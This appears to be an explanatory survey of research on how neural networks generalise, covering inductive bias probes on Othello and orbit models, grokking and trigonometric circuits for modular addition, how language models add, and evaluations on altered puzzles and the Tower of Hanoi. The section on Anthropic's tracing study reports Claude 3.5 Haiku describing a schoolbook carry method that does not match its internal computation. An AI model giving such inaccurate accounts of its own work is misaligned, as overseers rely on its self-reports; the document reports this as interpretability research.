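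A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a model has a world model, it should generalise according to the state. Their inductive bias probe trains copies of the model on many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, then examines each copy's answers to new inputs. Although it is called a probe, it does not read activations.

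Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The histories "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at position 3. The researchers give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random and train a copy of the model on 100 labelled histories. A copy that generalises by position should give these two histories the same label, whatever that label is. Over many such datasets, it should often give different labels to histories that end in different places. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer to input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two scores are

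$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$
$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

The first measures whether the model respects the state and the second whether it distinguishes between states. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained to predict legal moves in random Othello games scored 0.70 for treating different routes to the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training did not raise either score. The trained model confused different boards more often when they had the same legal moves, which suggests that it generalised partly by those moves rather than by the full board.

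This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT, because the experiments test different things. A model can use an internal representation of the board to predict moves, yet not rely on it when learning an unrelated task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues also found that the earlier training helped the transformer learn to judge which player had more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started untrained. A low score on the inductive bias probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about the state.

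The orbit model did poorly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities, often giving similar answers for very different states. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor. On a larger collection of simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple comparison method that was given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

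The orbits may not have contained enough information to work out the forces. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so the path does not reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. In the larger test, they included two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. The comparison method still had an advantage, because it was given the masses. But the researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements depend on both masses, and its predictions again implied a wrong law.

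They ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values were, and had to fill in 440 more. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in the models' training text, so the difficulty was in recognising where it applied.

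In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than tokens for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from the tokens' internal representations. A model without accurate distances is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

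Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When a model continued from its own predictions, small errors built up and sometimes sent the predicted planet into the sun. To reduce this, they added noise to the earlier positions during training. With both changes, the model predicted orbits more accurately than models that used tokens. But when it could use 100 earlier positions, it appeared to work like Kepler, from the shape of the orbit rather than the force. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

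The force emerged clearly only when they let the model see just the last two positions. The reason lies in how the movement works. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a_i$ is its acceleration towards the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the model needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. In this setting a linear probe accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force.

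A transformer can therefore learn a representation of gravitational force from orbits alone. But the researchers restricted its input because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, and every system they used had a sun of the same mass. They also relied on probes. They didn't edit the represented force to see whether the predictions changed, and they didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' test on new tasks.

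The model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented forces, because 100 positions average out noise better than two. A single planet orbiting a sun does follow an ellipse, including on orbits the model has never seen. Fitting an ellipse would fail if a third body pulled the planet off that path. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to handle such unfamiliar situations better, but they have not tested this.

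## Addition inside neural networks

The researchers who trained networks on orbits knew which law they were looking for, but they could trace only part of how each network reached its predictions. Addition is easier to study because the intended rule is short and exact, and networks small enough to analyze in detail can learn a version of it.

That version is modular addition, which works like a clock face. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again at 0, so 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7.

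### A late jump from memorising to generalising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations, mostly with modulus 97. Each number was a separate token rather than a string of digits, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. The researchers trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest.

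A network trained on half of the equations in a modular division table got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this late jump in accuracy grokking. Someone who stopped training after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

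The delay before networks generalise depends on the training set-up. When the training set was barely large enough for networks to generalise, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50% on one task. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together. On $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

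All the equations come from one table, so grokking is an improvement in performance within the training distribution, and an ordinary held-out test is enough to detect it.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

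The network turns each number into an angle. For modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency here, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of two numbers $a$ and $b$, it combines them using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
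$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Adding the numbers has become adding rotations, and the circle takes care of the remainder.

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, divide the circle into seven steps of about 51.4°. The number 5 lies at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 lies at 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

$$(-0.223)(-0.901)-(-0.975)(-0.434)\approx-0.22,$$
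$$(-0.975)(-0.901)+(-0.223)(-0.434)\approx0.975.$$

The point with this cosine and sine lies at 102.9°, two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2.

The network turns that point into an answer by giving each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which it computes using the same kind of identity. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. Adding a second frequency, which moves every number twice as far round the circle, makes the right answer stand out more.

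| Candidate $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

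Periodic patterns in the activations suggested this algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the components at those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components had been making the predictions slightly worse. Deleting the ten directions of activity that carry the sines and cosines to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

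Knowing the algorithm let them look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, but its loss on held-out pairs stayed flat. After that, the memorised answers faded and the held-out loss dropped suddenly. A test on held-out pairs at 9,000 passes would have made it look as if the network had only memorised its training examples, although much of the general rule was already in place.

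Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, so the penalty cannot be the only possible cause. Random noise in training may have had a similar effect.

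### Other ways to fill in the same table

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers use a method they called the "Pizza" algorithm, rather than the "Clock" that Nanda and colleagues had described. The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint's angle, measured from the centre, is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, and later parts of the network convert this half angle into the full one.

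*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings could change which method a network learned. A network's design also affected how many frequencies it used. Simple networks without attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used between three and eight. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a less similar design, an image-generating network that grokked modular addition from pictures of the numbers and still combined the numbers with the same identities.

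This is an unusually harmless case of underspecification. The table is finite, so once a Clock network and a Pizza network have both filled it in correctly, they give the same answer on every possible input, and the only way to tell them apart is to inspect the networks.

### How language models add

Large language models are trained on ordinary text, not just sums, and process numbers as digits or groups of digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) looked for the method four such models had learned, focusing on Llama 3 8B. The tests used numbers up to 1,000, which Llama represents as single tokens.

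Researchers ran a model on arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, replaced some of its activations with those from an unrelated problem, and measured how much the answer changed. This identified a small set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the arithmetic. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough.

Most of these units followed recognisable heuristics. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule alone leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 would cut them to 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could narrow these to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic method matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule.

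They then switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got many answers right partly because the heuristics overlap. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but those heuristics together gave the right answer slightly less support.

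The heuristics built up gradually in Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The researchers found no sign of the later switch to a general algorithm that happens in grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined the same kinds of model and found something much closer to the Clock. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B represented a number $a$ using one value that grows with $a$ and its position on four circles:

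$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The sum 36 + 59 shows why several circles are useful. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The positions of 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so a small inaccuracy would give a wrong answer. On the circle that repeats every 10, the two numbers are at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. This is the same position as 180°, which represents 5. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are 36° apart, so it gives the last digit much more reliably. For sums above 99, the value that grows with $a$ can supply the hundreds.

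Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J used these nine values by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserting a representation of the right number built only from those values. At best, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real activations. The account is less complete than the one for the small network. Like Nanda and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the answer's position on the circles mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. GPT-J also answered only 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 correctly, so a trigonometric method does not guarantee exact answers.

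The two descriptions overlap more than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to every result ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a position on the ten-number circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the models represent the numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual units do with them. Whether to call the whole process an "algorithm" is partly a question of wording, as it was with Othello-GPT's local rules. Its reliability depends on many approximate parts combining correctly.

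### An explanation that does not match the calculation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and describes two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, here near 92. The other works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The component that matches a 6 with a 9 also works outside written sums. It was active when the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. The model had to work out from the text that it needed to add, and then used the component to help produce "1995". The modular network cannot apply addition this broadly.

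When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people learn to do at school. That method is correct, but the trace shows no such procedure inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule it describes. Nor does a wrong self-report show that the model guessed. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short inputs. The model in this case answered at once, whereas steps written before an answer can become part of the calculation, because the model reads them as it continues.

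A model can get a sum right without correctly following the procedure it was given. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a column-by-column addition rule and told them to write out every stage. Qwen3 32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90.

### What goes wrong with longer numbers

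Each mechanism suggests its own kind of error. The modular network should make no errors on its addition table, and it can't be given numbers above 112 because it has no tokens for them. Claude's two paths could produce an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit, such as 85, if the estimate were too low. When numbers span several tokens, the model also has to line up the digits and pass carries from one column to the next. If it only estimates whether a column reaches ten, it should have the most trouble with column totals of 9 and 10.

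The errors of commercial models largely fit this picture. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made mistakes by 20 digits. Two kinds of error, misalignments and close carry errors, accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

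Claude's mistakes were mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with one or two left over at the end if the length is not a multiple of three, and it was noticeably more accurate when none were left over. The rule of addition is the same however the digits are grouped, so this pattern suggests that GPT-5 had trouble reading the numbers rather than adding them.

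The carry errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

About one column in five produces a close carry, so a sum of 100-digit numbers has around 20. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time would get all 20 right in only $0.99^{20}\approx82\%$ of sums. A person adding such numbers by hand would also sometimes make mistakes. A gradual decline in accuracy as numbers get longer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the rule, though the concentration of errors on close carries suggests that its carrying is approximate. Gemini did much better with access to code, usually by writing a short program. It failed when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

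Barman and colleagues found a much steeper fall in models they had fine-tuned on sums up to a fixed length. They also tried giving the models extra information about the numbers, or about which column each digit was in.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Extra help | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | None | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
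| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Separate input and output for numbers | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | Column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
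| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Something in Llama's method stopped working at the edge of the training data, because independent mistakes would have caused a much smaller drop in accuracy. If sums in the training range averaged eight digits and Llama made mistakes at a constant rate per digit, its 94.4% accuracy on those sums would imply an accuracy of about $0.944^{17/8}\approx88\%$ on 17-digit sums. It got almost none of the 16- and 17-digit sums right.

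*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes this failure to the way transformers encode each token's position, which often doesn't work at distances absent from training. The column positions in the table partly support that explanation. They supply no carrying procedure, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy from 0% to 34.2% on sums three or four digits longer than those in training. Some of the original failure must therefore have come from not matching up the right digits.

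After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe of Llama's activations on numbers below 1,000 predicted the last digit of the sum with 12.7% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With the number features, the probe reached 84.8%, but the model still failed on sums three or four digits longer than those in training. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble adding them.

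Among the larger models that received the column rule as an instruction, a constant rate of mistakes per digit roughly matches the decline of Qwen3 32B but not that of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35, compared with a predicted $0.9^7\approx48\%$. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82% to 0%, compared with a predicted 25%.

### An exact rule for one small table

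*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a system that understands addition should be able to extend it from 16 digits to a million, and that a model with 95% accuracy has not "basically learned it". That standard is hard to defend as stated, since it would also disqualify people who make careless mistakes in long sums. A more reasonable test is whether the mistakes look like slips in carrying out a general method, or whether the method itself fails, as it did for the fine-tuned models just past their training range.

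The grokked network passes the strict test as far as anyone can apply it, because the task has no inputs longer than those in its table. There is a good case that the network understands this table, because it filled in the 70% of pairs it had never seen using a method that reflects why the table has its pattern. A lookup table with all 12,769 answers would give the same outputs without containing that structure.

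This evidence doesn't show that the network understands addition, though. Its frequencies are multiples of $2\pi/113$, so they do not fit modulus 114, and nothing in its training indicated that the tokens stand for quantities. Power and colleagues point out that, for a network like this, adding modulo $p-1$ is the same task as multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$, except for the names of the symbols. For instance, modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5. The network has learned a circular pattern that addition shares with other operations.

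A fairer test of whether the network had learned modular addition in general would be to make the modulus part of the input, train the network on some moduli and test it on others. To pass, the network would need a rule for setting up the circle as well as one for moving around it.

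## Language models on altered puzzles and mathematics problems

A network that had learned modular addition in general would also handle a modulus it had never seen. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by changing a familiar problem while keeping the skill it requires. For example, they write numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. Addition works as usual, except that a column carries at nine. In base 9, 35 means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32 and 46 means 4 × 9 + 6 = 42. Their sum is 74, or 8 × 9 + 2, so 35 + 46 is 82 in base 9, not 81 as in base 10.

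### Familiar tasks with the details changed

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) called such variations counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The language models they tested, including GPT-4, could do some of them but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Base 10 is far more common in text than base 9, so we would expect this gap if the models' skill were tied partly to familiar conditions. The gap doesn't show that the models lacked the general method, since most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9.

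GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, keeps the rules of arithmetic but changes the numbers in school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark or adds irrelevant information. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) recount in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that both changes lowered the scores of common models. An irrelevant detail could mislead a model if, say, a child picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, five of them rather small, and the question is how many apples the child has. The answer is 70, but a model may subtract the five, as some pupils would, because school problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need.

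A drop in accuracy is harder to excuse when only the numbers in a problem have changed. The steps are the same, so either the model had partly memorised the original problems or the new arithmetic was harder for it.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

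One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, which makes their difference zero. That is possible only if their difference starts as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

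The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

Every model that Malek and colleagues tested did worse on the 97 trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and the reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers also read the models' explanations and found that the reasoning model o1 used material from the original puzzle in 38 of its 97 solutions. In 22, it gave a wrong answer by more or less reproducing the original solution. On the chameleon puzzle it correctly answered "yes", but its only reason was that the old argument no longer ruled this out, and it never mentioned pairing purple with yellow.

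The researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting to test whether the models could handle the simple logic at all. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
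| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The average score fell from 68% to 52% when the puzzles became trivial, then rose to 62% with the new setting. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle rather than from the logic. This estimate is rough because two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the first drafts of the new versions and may have made them clearer.

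A model might also treat the altered number as a typing error and answer the original puzzle. That would be a misreading of the question rather than a failure of logic, and the error would also disappear if the puzzle were given a new setting. People who know a riddle well sometimes answer an altered version from memory for much the same reason. o3 showed no drop on these 64 items, so the weakness already varied among models in early 2025.

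### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study of this kind makes puzzles longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving $n$ discs means moving the top $n-1$ out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

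$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1,$$

or 31 for five discs, 127 for seven and 255 for eight.

In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is built on. A program checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

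The written reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before finding a correct one, and past a certain size it found no correct solution. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their output limits.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, took the results as support for an argument he has made since 1998. He writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that neural networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. He concedes a weakness in the paper's argument, that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that we should expect a computer to be more reliable than a person. That is a fair expectation of a tool, but it doesn't tell us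 whether the model understood the puzzle.

Careless slips don't explain the collapse well, though. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at a little under 80% with seven discs and close to zero with eight. If Claude had made mistakes at a constant rate per move, 80% accuracy over 127 moves would imply about

$$0.8^{255/127}\approx 64\%$$

over 255 moves. With 25 attempts at each size, chance cannot account for the difference between 64% and almost nothing. Something about the way Claude handled the puzzle changed as it grew, as with the fine-tuned models that could not add numbers slightly longer than those in their training.

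Comparing puzzles suggests that familiarity affects performance. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, typically making its first error by about the fourth move. The search is small, because six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, allow at most 128 arrangements. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples of this size are rarer on the web, but admit they can't check this without knowing the training data. River Crossing also requires some search, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

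### Output limits, impossible puzzles and computer code

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the paper with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Malek and colleagues say the reply began as a joke but consider some of its criticisms legitimate.

One criticism is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes 2,550 tokens for eight discs, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not have listed a solution for 13 discs, and even a solution for 12 would have left limited room for reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before reaching it.

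Lawsen therefore suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early probably accounts for some of the failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves made before the stopping point. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

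Random sampling of tokens was not the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and slightly sooner, when it was set to always pick its most probable next token.

The criticism of River Crossing is correct but affects only part of the data. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original paper marked models wrong for not solving it. The revised version leaves those cases out. The models had already failed with three pairs, which is a solvable case.

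A smaller flaw in Blocks World is that the instructions asked for the shortest solution, even though the checking program accepted any that worked. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so some models may have failed while attempting a harder task than the one they were graded on.

The most interesting objection comes from Lawsen, who asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. So a lack of the general method does not explain the models' earlier failures.

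Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that using a tool well doesn't require understanding the problem. The first point is a good one for the Tower of Hanoi, since a model could recall the program without working anything out. But it also weakens their own use of long solutions as a test of reasoning, because writing out 255 moves is mostly a test of care once someone knows the method.

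The best evidence in "The Illusion of Thinking" is an experiment that put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, yet accuracy did not improve. The models may already have known the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which would explain why providing it didn't help, but the result was the same for Checkers Jumping, a less well-known puzzle. At least part of the models' difficulty was therefore in carrying out a procedure, whether or not they could state it. Some researchers use the term "Potemkin understanding" for a related failure, in which a model can explain a concept but can't apply it.

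A person with a real Tower of Hanoi can see where the discs are, while a model has to work out their positions from its own list of moves. As with the sliding puzzles, a fairer test would show the model the current position, its plan and the earlier positions.

### A shortcut in the reasoning steps

Written steps help a model keep track of a calculation, but they can also give it new cues to misuse. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such cues. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1 to get 7.

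Two kinds of model had nearly the same design and trained on the same expressions. One wrote all its steps in a single sequence and could look back at every earlier step. The other, a recursive model, started a fresh sequence for each part of the problem and passed only the answer back.

In one experiment, a deeply nested part of the expression produced a digit $z$, and the full expression was

$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{square}(z)),\,Y).$$

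During training, the researchers always chose $Y$ so that the final answer equalled $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring twice gives 81, whose last digit is 1, so $Y$ is 2 and the answer is 3. A model with access to the earlier 3 can copy it. The recursive model receives only the 1 and the 2 at the last step, so it has to add them. In the test, $Y$ no longer followed this pattern. With $Y=5$, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

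Both kinds of model were 100% accurate on new examples from the training distribution. When the researchers broke the pattern, the recursive model got 87.3% right and the model that saw every step got 7.0%. In 92.7% of cases, the latter gave the answer that copying would produce. Across six planted shortcuts, the models that saw every step scored between 0.3% and 14.7% once the shortcut stopped working, while the recursive models scored at least 86%.

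Yang and colleagues explain the result by the length of the rules. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all its training examples, and the true rule takes $k$ bits to describe. Few rules are that short, so a bad one is unlikely to fit every example by luck. With $n$ examples, the error on the training distribution is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

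If $k$ is 1,000, $n$ is 100,000 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.7%. A model with access to all the steps can imitate the recursive rule with a description only a constant factor longer, so the extra freedom adds little error on ordinary tests. But "copy the earlier digit" may be shorter than the true rule, and the bound does not apply when the data change.

The models that saw every step also did poorly on longer problems with no planted shortcut. They were trained on calculations of up to 595 tokens. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, they got 24.5% right, compared with 99.3% for the recursive models. On calculations more than five times as long, they got 9.7% right, compared with 76.4% for the recursive models.

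The planted-shortcut comparison favors the recursive model by design, because the researchers hid every planted shortcut from it. That model could still have learned a different shortcut contained within a single part of the problem. The networks had only about 10 million weights and were trained only on these expressions, so we can't infer from the study why Claude failed at the Tower of Hanoi. The study does show that training with correct written-out steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them as intended.

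### A planning puzzle in disguise

Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the logic of a block-stacking puzzle but changes the words. "Pick up" might become "attack", and "on top of" might become "craves". The instructions still state all the rules, so someone who reasoned only from the rules would find the puzzle as hard as before.

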